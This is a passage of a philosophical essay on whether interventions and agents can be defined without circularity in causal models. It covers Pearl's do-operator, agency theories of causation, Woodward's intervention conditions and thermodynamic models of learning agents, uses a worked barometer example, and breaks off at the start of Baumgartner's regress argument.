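# Agents and interventions in formal models: can an agent's actions on the world be defined without presupposing the agent?

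## What an intervention is, and where the agent stands in a formal model

In the theory of causation, an intervention is a change made to one part of a system from outside the system, leaving the other parts to respond as they ordinarily would. For example, a doctor who gives a drug to patients who would not otherwise have taken it intervenes on their treatment. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists use interventions to distinguish causes from correlations. Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. An agent is anything that can bring about such changes by acting on the world.

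It is hard to explain what an intervention is without mentioning somebody who intervenes, or what an agent is without mentioning what it can do. Much of the formal work on this problem builds on or reacts against structural causal models, the systems of equations that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made central to the study of cause and effect.

### Seeing a low barometer and setting one

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write such a model as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is the set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. V is the set of endogenous variables, and F is the set of equations that determine their values, one for each variable in V.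 P(U) is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. It is the only source of chance in the model, because the equations fix every endogenous value once the exogenous values are given.

Take a barometer. Low air pressure brings the needle down and also brings storms, while the needle has no effect on the weather. Let A = 1 stand for low pressure, B = 1 for a low reading and S = 1 for a storm, with 0 for the opposite in each case. With invented probabilities, and background factors that are independent of each other, the equations are:

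- A = U₁, where U₁ is 1 on 25% of days.
- B = A if U₂ = 0, and B = 1 − A if U₂ = 1, where U₂ is 1 on 10% of days (the instrument misreads).
- S = A × U₃, where U₃ is 1 on 80% of days (a storm needs low pressure, and usually follows it).

The pressure is low on 250 of 1,000 typical days. The barometer reads low on 225 of those days and on 75 of the other 750, so there are 300 low readings in all. A storm comes on four fifths of the 225 days when the pressure and the reading are both low, so 180 of the 300 low readings go with a storm. Somebody who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm, P(S = 1 | B = 1), at 180/300, or 0.6.

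Now suppose that a hand pushes the needle to "low" every morning, whatever the weather. The second equation no longer describes the needle, so B = 1 replaces it. The other two equations and the probabilities of the background factors do not change. There are still 250 days of low pressure and 200 storms, but all 1,000 days now have a low reading, so the chance of a storm on a day with a low reading is 20%. Pearl's do-operator denotes this replacement, and the result is written P(S = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.2. The reading no longer carries any information about the weather, because the deleted equation was the only link between the needle and the pressure.

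| | Chance of a storm if one sees this | Chance of a storm if one sets this |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer low | 60% | 20% |
| Barometer high | about 3% | 20% |
| Pressure low | 80% | 80% |
| Pressure not low | 0% | 0% |

Seeing the pressure and setting it lead to the same prediction about storms, because in this model nothing that affects the pressure affects storms by another route. When seeing and setting lead to different predictions, the difference can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues build a model in which doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with hypertension, who in this made-up population all have a natural resistance to the disease. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. If the treatment equation is replaced with the constant 1, so that everybody takes the drug, 25% survive. If the drug is withheld from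 everybody, 40% survive.

This surgery requires more than a set of equations. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a lecture he first gave in 1996, uses the example of a device with a multiplier and an adder, described by Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. Setting Y to 0 strikes out the multiplier's equation and gives Z = 1. But the same two equations, rearranged, also describe a device that runs the other way, from Z to Y to X. In that device, setting Y to 0 strikes out the equation linking Y to Z, which gives X = 0 and leaves Z free. Algebra alone cannot distinguish the two devices. A causal model also specifies which equation belongs to which variable, and this assignment is already causal information.

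The idea of wiping out equations is older than Pearl's work. Pearl credits it to the economist Herman Wold, writing in 1960, but Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to econometrics in the 1940s.

### Who moves the needle

The barometer model has variables for the pressure, the reading and the storm, and background factors for each, but no variable for an agent. The agent comes in only when somebody replaces one equation with another. That step turns the first model into the second and is not part of either.

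Adding the hand as a further variable still leaves the agent outside the model. Let H = 1 mean that the hand pushes, and give the needle a new equation in which H = 1 forces a low reading. Like any other variable, H either has an equation, in which case the hand moves when its causes move it, or is exogenous, in which case it is a background factor with a probability, much like the instrument's error. To ask what would happen if the agent chose to push, we remove whatever governed H and set it to 1, which is again an action from outside the model. Pearl sometimes draws a variable of this kind, with an arrow into the variable that it sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, by the philosopher James Woodward, points out that both the variable and the arrow seem dispensable.

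Exogenous variables need not represent an agent, even though they too lie outside the model. P(U) only summarises the state of the world beyond the model, and nobody need choose the variables' values. Whether a variable is exogenous can also depend on the question, as an example in Pearl's lecture shows. When economists build a model from past data, taxation is endogenous, because tax rates respond to economic conditions and political pressure. When an official asks what a new rate would do, taxation becomes exogenous. Nothing in the economy need have changed, but the official is now using the model instead of being part of what it describes.

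Whoever sets and measures a model's variables without being represented among them can be called an "outside experimenter". Bareinboim and colleagues require that the changes come from outside the modelled system, and they add in a footnote that in many settings this simply means that an agent outside the system intervenes deliberately. The experimenter also has to decide which variables belong in the model. The interventions must be independent of the background factors, or the comparison is worthless. Randomised trials secure this independence by assigning treatment by chance, as with a coin flip. On Pearl's account, the statistician Ronald Fisher saw that the coin flip breaks the old link between patient and treatment, because we assume that nothing about the patient affects the coin. The experimenter's independence is therefore itself an assumption about something the original equations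 leave out.

Pearl has at times described the whole operation as pure mathematics. In a comment on *Causation without Manipulation* (2015), a post on his blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he compares it to taking a partial derivative, which one can do to a system of equations without claiming that the result describes how heat flows in an engine. Whether a real act matches do(B = 1) is a separate question, and depends on whether the act disturbs only the mechanism that normally governs B. Pushing the barometer's needle down with a finger meets this condition. Carrying the barometer up a mountain also lowers the reading, but it does so by changing the pressure around the instrument, and the model would need more variables to cover that. The do-operator is therefore well defined whether or not there are any agents, so its definition gives no information about what an agent is.

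### Putting the whole universe in the model

In his lecture, Pearl considers a model that includes everything, even the experimenter, as part of a reply to Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1913 that advanced sciences have no use for the word "cause". The laws of physics are symmetrical, in that any one of force, mass and acceleration can be computed from the other two, yet we say that force causes acceleration and never the reverse. Pearl answers that "A causes B" and "B causes A" describe different surgeries, one on the equation for A and one on the equation for B, and so compare two altered models. He then imagines Russell objecting that there is only one world, with one set of equations, and he concedes the point. If the model includes the entire universe, he writes, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing then distinguishes the manipulator from the manipulated.

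Pearl argues that scientists escape this because they never model everything. They choose one piece of the universe to study and reduce the rest to boundary conditions. This choice creates the asymmetry that the laws lack. Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand-and-eye system. The whole system is a cloud of particles and photons obeying a symmetrical equation. If we study only the part with the object, the motion of the hand causes a ray of light to change its angle, but if we study only the part with the brain, the ray of light causes the hand to move. Pearl concludes that how we divide up the universe determines the direction of cause and effect.

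The drawing may show less than that. Hand, light and brain form a loop, and a model with time-indexed variables could include both the claim that the hand's position now affects the light a moment later and the claim that the light affects where the hand goes next. The two cuts would then pick out different parts of the loop without reversing any causal relation. But the cut does change which part is the outside manipulator, and that matters more here than the direction of the arrow. The hand manipulates the light under one cut and is manipulated by it under the other. If we choose the cut, then it seems we also choose what is doing the acting.

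The larger claim, that causality vanishes from a model of everything, is disputed. Reutlinger (2012) argues in *Getting Rid of Interventions* that an account of what causal statements mean does not need interventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his objection to Pearl, there is no obvious difficulty in imagining the whole universe in a different state at one time and using the laws to work out its later states. This doesn't require anyone outside the universe to set its state. Woodward replies in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* with an observation from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. If setting a state only means plugging in values and calculating, one can calculate backwards just as easily, and today's state would come out as a cause of yesterday's. This seems right as far as it goes, since plugging in values shows that the states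 depend on each other but not which causes which. Reutlinger's side could add that causes come before their effects, but then the order of time would supply the direction of causation, and one would still want to know why causation follows that order.

### Two circles and three questions

These difficulties come from two circular definitions. One defines causation in terms of intervention, which is itself defined in terms of causation. Suppose we say that pressure causes storms because an intervention on the pressure would change the chance of a storm. To count as an intervention, an event has to cause the pressure to change and leave the storm's own equation unchanged, and both of these are causal conditions.

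Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, sorts theories by how they relate causation to intervention. Some reduce causation to a notion of manipulation that their proponents take to be free of causal content. Others, including Pearl's, treat causation as primitive and define interventions in terms of it. Woodward defines each in terms of the other, with conditions on interventions that don't mention the particular causal relation being tested. Baumgartner grants that such a pair of definitions can be informative, but argues that nobody could use it to discover a cause. To establish that a push on the needle is an intervention, one must first show that the push causes the needle to move, which requires an intervention on the push, and so on without end.

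The other circle concerns agents and actions. Suppose a sleeper's arm drops onto the barometer and knocks the needle to "low". This removes the needle's equation from the model, just as an experimenter's push does, and the chance of a storm is 20% in both cases. Yet only the experimenter has acted. The natural explanation is that an action is something an agent does, rather than something that happens to its body. But an agent is naturally defined as something that can act. The model cannot break this circle, because it represents the sleeper's case and the experimenter's in the same way.

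It is easy to slide between three questions here, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Pearl's lecture suggests that causation needs interventions, since causation disappears when interventions do. But in a later paper, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he holds that causal relations exist independently of interventions, which are only a convenient means of studying nature. Obesity can shorten life even if nobody can change a person's weight without also changing diet or exercise. To explain what do(obesity = x) means in such a case, he imagines "Lady Nature" changing the fat content of a muscle and nothing else. She seems to be the outside experimenter again, now with unlimited powers.

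Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, looks for the direction of causation in structures of laws whose exogenous terms are independent of each other, which doesn't require anyone to act on the system. The barometer illustrates how this might work. If its equation is reversed to give the pressure from the reading and the instrument's error, the exogenous terms are no longer independent, because the error occurs on 25% of days with a low reading and on under 4% of days with a high one. With only two variables, a differently chosen error term could restore independence, so the approach needs larger structures to determine the direction.

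The case that interventions don't need agents looks strong. If rust seizes the needle at "low", for reasons unconnected with the weather, the needle's equation stops holding, just as it does when someone sets the needle by hand. Scientists call such events natural experiments, and the Stanford entry stresses that a process involving no living thing can qualify as an intervention if it has the right causal history. One can therefore hold that causation is a matter of what would happen under interventions and still deny that it has anything special to do with people. But the rust must come from outside the three equations, so the worry about a model of everything remains.

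A theory that explains causation by what agents can bring about must be able to pick out agents without already referring to what they do, and it needs an account of agency that does not itself draw on causation. As the Stanford entry observes, this pushes such theories towards treating human action as something other than an ordinary causal transaction. A theory that defines interventions without mentioning agents does not have this problem, but its definition does not help identify agents, since the rust meets the same conditions for an intervention as the hand.

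## Defining causation by what a free agent could bring about

Agency theories of causation assume that people act freely, and explain cause and effect in terms of what someone could bring about by acting. If this worked, causation and intervention would no longer have to be defined in terms of each other, since an intervention would be something a free agent does. Buzzoni (2014), in *The Agency Theory of Causality, Anthropomorphism, and Simultaneity*, names Hugo Dingler and R. G. Collingwood as probably the first philosophers to develop the idea methodically, in 1938 and 1940. Georg Henrik von Wright gave it an influential form in 1971, and Peter Menzies and Huw Price restated it in terms of probability in 1993.

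### Doing something and bringing something about

Von Wright holds that when we call one event the cause of another, we think of the pair "under the aspect of (possible) action". He explains that "p is the cause of q" means that I could bring about q if I could do p (quoted by Woodward in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*). The obvious objection is that doing p already means causing p to happen.

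Von Wright answers by separating an action's result from its further consequences. When someone lowers a barometer's needle, the result is that the needle is low. If the needle stays up, nobody has lowered it. Von Wright therefore considers the link between an act and its result logical, and thinks it is a mistake to call the act a cause of its result. Causation holds only between the result and its consequences, such as somebody reading the low needle and cancelling a picnic. He accepts that this answer makes human action as basic a concept as causality.

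The answer seems to depend on how we describe the act. A flood-damaged house is by definition a house that a flood has damaged, yet the flood still caused the damage. Suppose a gust of wind knocks the needle down an instant before the finger reaches it. The needle is low, as the person intended, but she has not lowered it. It is hard to explain why not without saying that her finger didn't cause the needle to move. If von Wright refuses to analyse "she lowered it" any further, he cannot explain what distinguishes an act from a movement that happens to have the right outcome.

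Von Wright also held that the agent must always be outside the system. Buzzoni quotes him as saying that we can establish that a system is closed only if some agent outside it can start it off from a state it would not otherwise have entered. Von Wright thought the concept of causation presupposes freedom, because we grasp cause and effect only through the idea of doing things, but he did not extend this claim to causation itself. Buzzoni defends a stronger version, in which an experiment has to begin with an action guided by an aim and not determined by prior causes, so no description of human beings as mere links in a causal chain could be complete. On this view, a larger model would still need an experimenter outside it.

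### Agent probabilities

Menzies and Price hold that an event A causes a distinct event B if and only if making A happen would be an effective way for a free agent to achieve B. They make "effective" precise using what they call agent probabilities. The agent probability of B given A is the probability B would have if one chose to realise A, and they treat that choice as having no history. A causes B if this probability is higher than the unconditional probability of B. If the two are equal, any correlation between A and B is spurious.

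In the barometer model, storms come on 20% of all days and on 60% of days with a low reading. Freely pushing the needle to "low" leaves the chance of a storm at 20%, so the reading does not cause storms. Freely lowering the air pressure, if anyone could, would raise the chance to 80%, so the pressure causes storms.

Pearl's do-operator gives the same probabilities as Menzies and Price's account, but Pearl derives them from a model that already contains causal information. Menzies and Price hope to derive them from the agent's point of view alone, without a causal model, which is why they think they can reduce causation to agency.

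Menzies and Price expected the charge of circularity, since bringing something about is a causal notion, and they answered it by comparing causation with colour. Suppose that to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. This definition would be circular if people needed the concept of red to learn what "looks red" means, but adults can teach a child the phrase by pointing at red things. Menzies and Price argue that, similarly, everyone has experienced doing one thing and thereby achieving another from an early age. In their description, we act, wanting a later event and believing that our action makes it more likely, and the event follows. They conclude that we are acquainted with bringing things about before we have any concept of cause.

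Woodward objected that people learn causal concepts largely through practical skills and built-in mechanisms, rather than by attending to conscious experiences. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that he and Menzies meant "experience" in the sense used in job advertisements for which applicants need teaching experience, meaning they must have taught and not just watched somebody teach.

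Even on that reading, each person's experience acquaints her only with her own actions. Woodward distinguishes three kinds of agent. The first learns only what follows its own movements, the second also recognises the same relation when others act, and the third recognises it even when nobody acts. Only the third has a fully causal viewpoint. Price now thinks that a full defence of the 1993 theory would need to explain how we get from the private case to the public one, as philosophers have tried to do for colour.

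He also makes a larger concession, that "agency" is a bad answer to the question of what a world must contain for there to be causation, because agency is a special case of causation. He likens that answer to making bricks out of other bricks. He therefore changes the project from metaphysics to what he calls philosophical anthropology, which asks why creatures like us came to talk in causal terms. On this view, our ancestors had to be agents to acquire causal concepts, but they did not have to think of themselves as agents, and the anthropologist who describes them may use causal words freely.

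This avoids the circularity but gives up much of the original ambition, because the revised theory explains how agents come to speak of causes without explaining what makes them agents.

### Free acts that mislead

Woodward's most damaging objections concern whether the definition gives the right answers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and freely decides to set the barometer to match. In the barometer model, she would set the needle to "low" on the 250 low-pressure days out of 1,000, and storms would follow on 200 of them, so the chance of a storm when she lowers the needle is 80%, against 20% overall. The chance is 60% when the untouched instrument reads "low". Her free act strengthens the spurious correlation because she copies the pressure without the instrument's errors. Her act is still free, whether "free" means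 uncoerced or without a deterministic cause.

Menzies and Price have a possible defence, because agent probabilities belong to the agent's perspective and not to a bystander's. An experimenter who has just seen that the pressure is low puts the chance of a storm at 80%, whether or not she touches the needle. The needle looks useful only to somebody who watches it without knowing the pressure. Fernandes develops a similar view in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*. She explains causation in terms of the evidence that somebody needs when choosing a means to an end, as when Tamsin takes an umbrella to stay dry.

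But the defence works only if agents know what influences them. In another of Woodward's examples, patients' health subconsciously influences an experimenter's decisions about who gets a drug. His choices are voluntary, and he has no information that would correct his probabilities, so the drug appears to him to work when it may be useless. One can add the condition that the free act must not be correlated with any other cause of A, and Woodward finds hints of this in Price's earlier work. As he points out, this condition has nothing to do with freedom in the ordinary sense. It also relies on the concept of a cause, which the definition is meant to explain.

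The added condition would not rule out a different kind of mistake. Suppose that 30% of untreated patients recover from an illness, and that 50% recover if a doctor gives them a certain pill, but only because receiving a pill raises their hopes, and the drug in it does nothing. Even if the doctor chooses her patients by tossing a coin, so that her act is independent of everything about them, taking the drug will be correlated with recovery, because her act affects recovery by a route that does not pass through the drug. To exclude this case, we have to require that her act affect recovery only through the drug, which is again a causal requirement.

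Price accepts Woodward's point but denies that it refutes the agency view. He borrows an example from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in which John, who works in a tie shop, learns that ties can look a different colour under electric light. John still judges colours by looking, but he learns when to correct what he sees. Price suggests that we similarly begin by assuming that whatever reliably follows our actions is their effect, and then learn to revise such judgements.

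This answer is better than it may first appear, because further actions can expose the mistake about the pill. A doctor who mixes the drug into a patient's food without telling him will find that it does not help, and she doesn't need a definition of intervention to notice this. But a theory of what causation is must say why the secret dose is the better test, and the reason seems to be that a secret dose cannot help the patient by raising his hopes. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, argues that this is a general pattern. In his view, the main fault of the older theories is that their conditions are too weak to guarantee that one thing causes another, rather than their circularity or their focus on human beings. He adds that the theories become viciously circular once their conditions are strengthened enough.

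### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can move continental plates. If causes are means that an agent could use, it is unclear what it means to say that the friction caused the earthquake.

Von Wright discussed the eruption of Vesuvius, which destroyed Pompeii. People cannot make volcanoes erupt, but he proposed that we break the eruption and the destruction down into smaller events. A falling stone kills a man if it hits his head, and a roof collapses under a certain load. We know these connections from experience, and in each the cause is the sort of thing people can manipulate. This is plausible for Pompeii, where the stones and roofs were of ordinary size. It is much less plausible for two galaxies that attract each other, because people cannot manipulate any part of that process.

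Menzies and Price considered appealing to an ideal agent who could move tectonic plates, but rejected the idea because some dispositions disappear or are masked when anyone tries to trigger them. They appealed to resemblance instead. They hold that certain intrinsic, non-causal features of a situation explain why an agent can bring about one event by means of another. If another pair of events shares these features, we may infer that they too are cause and effect. Seismologists can manipulate artificial models of moving plates that resemble the real plates in the essential respects.

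Woodward asks in which respects a model must resemble the real thing. A small model can look very like the real thing and still mislead, because processes that hardly matter on a laboratory bench may dominate at the scale of a continent. A good model seems to be one in which the same causal processes are at work. If so, we need a notion of causal similarity that does not come from our experience as agents, and the reduction of causation to agency fails. It also doesn't help much to say that the plates would cause an earthquake if human beings could move them. The very early universe was too hot for atoms, let alone agents, and Woodward doubts that we know what to imagine when we place a human experimenter there.

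Buzzoni replies that ordinary experiments face the same difficulty, because any experiment idealises, and extending its result beyond the laboratory is as uncertain in principle as extending a model's result to a star. Astronomers can also pass a star's light through a spectroscope or observe the star from somewhere else, even though they cannot change how it emits light. These points help to explain how we can know about causes that we cannot manipulate, but Woodward's objection concerns what the causal claim means, which an account of our evidence does not settle.

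Price replies that the objection applies to Woodward too. Woodward believes that there is causation inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, so he must also extend causal notions from familiar cases to remote ones. Either he relies on non-causal similarities, which Woodward himself says are not available, or he relies on general principles such as the symmetries of physics, in which case Menzies and Price may do the same. I think this reply should not persuade a reader who wants a reduction, because Woodward never promised one and can appeal to causal similarity.

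The reply does more for Price's later view, which gives up the reduction too.

### Whose point of view?

Critics also complain that agency theories make causation depend on us. Woodward calls it "bizarre and magical" to suppose that our ability to manipulate things brings causal connections into existence. Menzies and Price had answered this objection, again by comparing causation to colour. They argued that sunsets were red before anybody saw them, because we apply our own standards when we describe the distant past. Only the concept of red depends on human beings. They also thought that the concept of cause could hardly vary between agents. Stronger or weaker agents would arrive at the same causal relations by reasoning from resemblance, and only creatures with no power to act, like the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined, would lack the concept.

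Price now sees more room for variation. He imagines agents in a part of the universe where entropy (roughly, disorder) increases in the opposite direction of time from ours. They would remember what we call the future and plan for what we call the past, and they would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects. He compares the disagreement to the use of the word "foreigner". Foreigners are real, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking, so people on each side of a border can apply the word to those on the other side without either group being mistaken.

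The comparison rests on an account of deliberation. People making a decision divide the world into options, which the decision can settle, and fixtures, which it cannot. Whatever they know, or could find out before choosing, must be a fixture, because they cannot treat something both as information for the decision and as something the decision will settle. For somebody wondering whether to push the barometer's needle, the needle's position is an option and the air pressure is a fixture. Agents with a reversed sense of time would draw the line elsewhere, since they could know things that we regard as still open.

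In a less exotic case, a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. We do not blame a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some, because we treat the stranger's behaviour as fixed. Woodward himself accepts that our view of what is a serious possibility affects such judgements.

Popa (2016), in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, argues that a notion can depend on agents and still be objective. If deliberation has the same structure for every agent, the truth of causal claims will not vary with what a particular agent wants or can do. She adds that Woodward's theory also depends on agents, because it defines direct causes relative to a set of variables, and somebody has to choose the set. Woodward answers that once we specify our goals, it is an objective matter which variables serve them.

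Popa's argument works well for differences in strength or desire. It works less well for Price's time-reversed agents, who deliberate just as we do but divide options from fixtures differently. To agree with us about causes, they would also have to share our orientation in time. Every agent we know of shares it, so the disagreement may never arise in practice, but a shared structure of deliberation does not explain why.

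Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, looks to the world, rather than to agents, to explain why causation has a direction. She assumes a thermodynamic gradient, meaning that entropy increases in one direction of time, and finds that this makes the pathways that interventions can exploit objectively asymmetric. In a commentary on her account of this "practical arrow", Price objects that it leaves out why we cannot affect the past, and that explaining this requires the time-asymmetry of agents themselves. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since agents presumably owe their asymmetry to the same gradient. The remaining dispute is whether one can fully describe the direction of causation without mentioning agents.

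### A machine with an agent's perspective

If agents supply the direction of causation, it would be good to describe agents without relying on human experience. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) offers such a description in terms of thermodynamics. Its "causal agent" is a physical system of limited size, kept away from equilibrium by a source of usable energy. The agent has sensors, actuators that act on the world, a memory that records what both have done, and a learning mechanism that represents the correlations between the two records.

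Milburn and Shrapnel illustrate this with a device that fires particles at a small hill of potential energy. At first, half of the particles have too little energy to cross the hill and so return to the device, while the other half cross it and enter an absorber. The actuator record stores whether each particle had low or high energy, and the sensor record stores whether it returned. The device gets a reward for each return, so it learns to fire low-energy particles. Milburn and Shrapnel describe this from the inside as learning that low energy causes a return. An outside observer without access to the records sees only a source of heat that now warms the absorber more slowly, and can describe everything without mentioning causes.

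In the model, a sensor starts in a low-energy state and the world does work on it, whereas an actuator starts in a high-energy state and does work on the world when it fires. Running the equations backwards in time turns each into the other. This gives Price's reversed agents a physical counterpart. Milburn and Shrapnel speculate that no agent could discover from its own learning which way time runs in the universe at large.

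Standard learning theory can account for how the agent learns. In another example, the agent has two switches and one sensor, and has to work out which rule connects them. Two binary inputs and one binary output allow 16 possible rules. Milburn and Shrapnel use a result from learning theory to calculate that the agent needs at least (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln 16) trials to find a rule with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error rate of 5% and a probability of 99%, that comes to 148 trials.

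Because the agent can set its switches at random, it avoids the mistake of the experimenter who copies the air pressure. Randomness plays the role here that Menzies and Price intended for freedom. The placebo problem is harder to avoid. If firing the actuator also jolts the sensor directly, the agent will learn a reliable rule that has nothing to do with the hill, and it won't be able to detect the mistake from its two records.

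Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, use a non-human agent of this kind to examine the charge that causal relations would have been different if humans had been different. Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023), in *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, add the thermodynamic principle that a learning agent makes the fewest errors when it dissipates the least power. They also state a strong version of the philosophical claim, that causal relations are simply relations between the internal physical states of a causal agent. Taken literally, this revives the problem of the early universe, which would have contained no causal relations because it contained no such agents. They could use Price's reply about sunsets, but they would then have to distinguish the concept of cause, which depends on agents, from the relations it picks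 out, which do not.

The physical account removes human beings from the definition, but it still depends on a line between the agent and the world. A signal from inside the agent counts as an action, and one from outside counts as a sensation. Milburn and Shrapnel hold that physics determines where this line falls, given the relevant scales of space, time and energy.

They acknowledge a further gap that Price pointed out. Their agent can pick its actions at random and still learn everything it needs to, and they concede that it would be hard to call such actions its own. They write that the model is too simple to ground the idea of an agent's will. The agent's memory registers an action when the actuator has spent enough time out of its waiting state, so it would presumably record a long enough random fluctuation as an action too, much as the sleeper's arm lowers the needle without the sleeper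 doing anything.

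## Defining interventions by causal conditions alone

The experimenter who copied the air pressure and the doctor whose pill raised her patients' hopes both acted freely, yet both got the wrong answer. Woodward concluded that freedom is not what makes an experiment good. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he keeps the idea that a cause is a means of changing its effect, but replaces the free agent with a list of causal conditions. Anything that meets the conditions counts as an intervention, whether it is a human action, a coin toss or a patch of rust.

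### Four conditions, four bad experiments

Suppose we want to know whether a barometer's reading causes storms. Call the reading X and the storm Y, and let I stand for whatever we use to change the reading. Air pressure causes both X and Y. Under Woodward's definition, which Baumgartner quotes in full, I is an "intervention variable" for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | A bad experiment that it excludes | The fault in the graph |
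|---|---|---|
| 1. I causes X. | Someone presses on the glass, and the needle does not move. | There is no arrow from I to X. |
| 2. I acts as a switch: at some values of I, X depends on I and on nothing else. | Someone pushes too weakly to hold the needle down against high pressure. | The arrow from pressure to X survives. |
| 3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. | A machine lowers the needle by lowering the air pressure over the whole district. | I → pressure → Y |
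| 4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a path avoiding X. | Someone pushes the needle whenever her knee aches, and her knee aches when the pressure is low. | pressure → knee → I |

The weak push is the least obvious failure. Suppose it moves the needle to "low" whenever the pressure is low, and otherwise leaves the barometer with its usual errors. Over 1,000 days, the barometer would read "low" on 325 days, and storms would come on 200 of those 325 days. The chance of a storm given a low reading would be about 62%, compared with 20% if the push were firm.

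Condition 3 also excludes the placebo case. Condition 4 mentions only statistical independence, so it would exclude even an experimenter whose pushes matched the pressure by luck.

An intervention is the event in which I takes a value and thereby fixes the value of X. It is always relative to some Y. A firm push on the needle is an intervention on the reading with respect to storms. But if the experimenter's finger leaves a print, the same push is not an intervention on the reading with respect to fingerprints, because it causes the print directly.

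Woodward then defines causation in terms of interventions. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while further interventions hold the other variables in the set fixed. Indirect causes work through chains of direct ones.

Holding other variables fixed matters when a cause affects an outcome by two routes that cancel out. Suppose a course of exercise burns off two kilograms but increases people's appetites just enough to put two kilograms back on. Making people exercise would not change their weight, so in one sense exercise does not affect it. But exercise is still a direct cause of weight, because it would lower people's weight if we also kept their meals the same.

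These conditions don't mention people, and Woodward gives human action no special logical status. On his account, whether a person's action counts as an intervention depends only on its causal features, not on the experience of acting.

### Pearl's setting intervention

Pearl's do-operator needs no variable I, because it replaces the equation for X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "setting intervention", since it does not restrict what sets X or require that anything could set it.

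The difficulty is the requirement that all the other mechanisms stay intact. If the reading did cause storms, those mechanisms would include the one leading from the reading to storms. To establish that a push was an intervention, we would therefore have to establish that it left any such mechanism alone. Anyone who tried to explain what it is for X to cause Y in terms of interventions would already have mentioned the connection between X and Y in defining an intervention.

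This is not a problem for Pearl, who treats causation as primitive, but it would be for Woodward. His conditions therefore describe how the intervention variable I relates to everything else, but not how X relates to its effects.

The Stanford entry makes a smaller objection to Pearl's definition of a causal effect as the whole distribution that Y would have if we set X to some value. In the barometer model, the causal effect of a low reading on storms would then be a 20% chance of a storm, although the reading contributes nothing. Comparing two interventions is more natural. Setting the needle to "low" instead of "high" does not change the chance of a storm, while setting the pressure to "low" instead of "not low" raises it by 80 percentage points. We can also calculate these differences with Pearl's operator, so the objection applies to his definition and not to his method.

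Woodward's approach has its own difficulty, since he requires a *possible* intervention and so has to say what "possible" means. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull on the sea without affecting the sea in some other way. Moving the moon might take another massive body, for example, and that body would raise tides itself, which would violate condition 3. Woodward replies that an intervention need not be physically possible. It is enough that we can use a well-supported theory, here Newton's, to work out coherently what would happen if only the moon's pull were different.

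This notion of possibility is generous, but it still rules out some causal claims. Physicists can prepare pairs of entangled particles so that the spin of one is lawfully related to the spin of the other. If a theory lets us simply set one spin and calculate the other, the first looks like a cause of the second. But physicists commonly take certain theorems to imply that nobody can use one spin to manipulate the other, so a theory that requires a possible intervention can deny that there is any causation between them. The requirement can also help distinguish cause from effect, when possible interventions on one variable change a second but no possible intervention on the second changes the first. However, according to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the four conditions in a sense already contain this asymmetry.

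### Is the circle vicious?

Woodward's definition of an intervention does not mention an agent, but every condition in it is causal. His theory is circular in more ways than the agency theories were, because we must know not only whether I causes X, but also whether I overrides the other causes of X, whether it affects Y other than through X, and whether it is correlated with other causes of Y.

Woodward defends the definition by arguing that we can recognise an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. To test whether the reading causes storms, we need to know that the push moves the needle, that it overrides the pressure, and that it neither affects storms by another route nor varies with their other causes. This is all causal information, but none of it is about whether the reading causes storms. The Stanford entry adds that something like this must be right, because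 people learn about causes from experiments, which they could not do if they had to know the result before recognising an experiment.

Woodward's theory is circular but not empty, because it differs from rival theories about what causes what. On one kind of process theory, a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous process that carries energy or momentum. When a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, nothing passes from the gardener to the plant, so on such a theory her failure did not cause the death. On Woodward's theory it did, because an intervention that made her water the plant would have saved it. The two theories would also differ about gravity if it acted instantly at a distance.

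Suppose that a decision is distinct from a brain state but cannot change unless the brain state changes too, and that the brain state has its own causal path to the movement of an arm. Any attempt to intervene on the decision will then be correlated with another cause of the movement, which violates condition 4. Baumgartner concludes that, on Woodward's definitions, such a decision does not cause the arm to move. Philosophers who think that the mind depends on the brain in this way, and that decisions cause movements, would have to give up one of these beliefs or change the definitions.

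Woodward has responded to cases of this kind by changing what follows when an intervention is impossible. According to Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, the best reading of Woodward's 2003 definition makes "X causes Y" false whenever no intervention on X with respect to Y is possible. By 2008, Woodward held that such a claim lacks a clear sense. This change has an odd effect on the claim that everything causes itself. Nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself, so the older reading makes the claim false, as most philosophers would want, but the newer one makes it meaningless.

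### The regress

Baumgartner's objection concerns the use of these definitions to discover causes. Take a firm push on the needle, and call it I₁:

1. To show that I₁ is an intervention variable for the reading, we must show that I₁ causes the reading to change.
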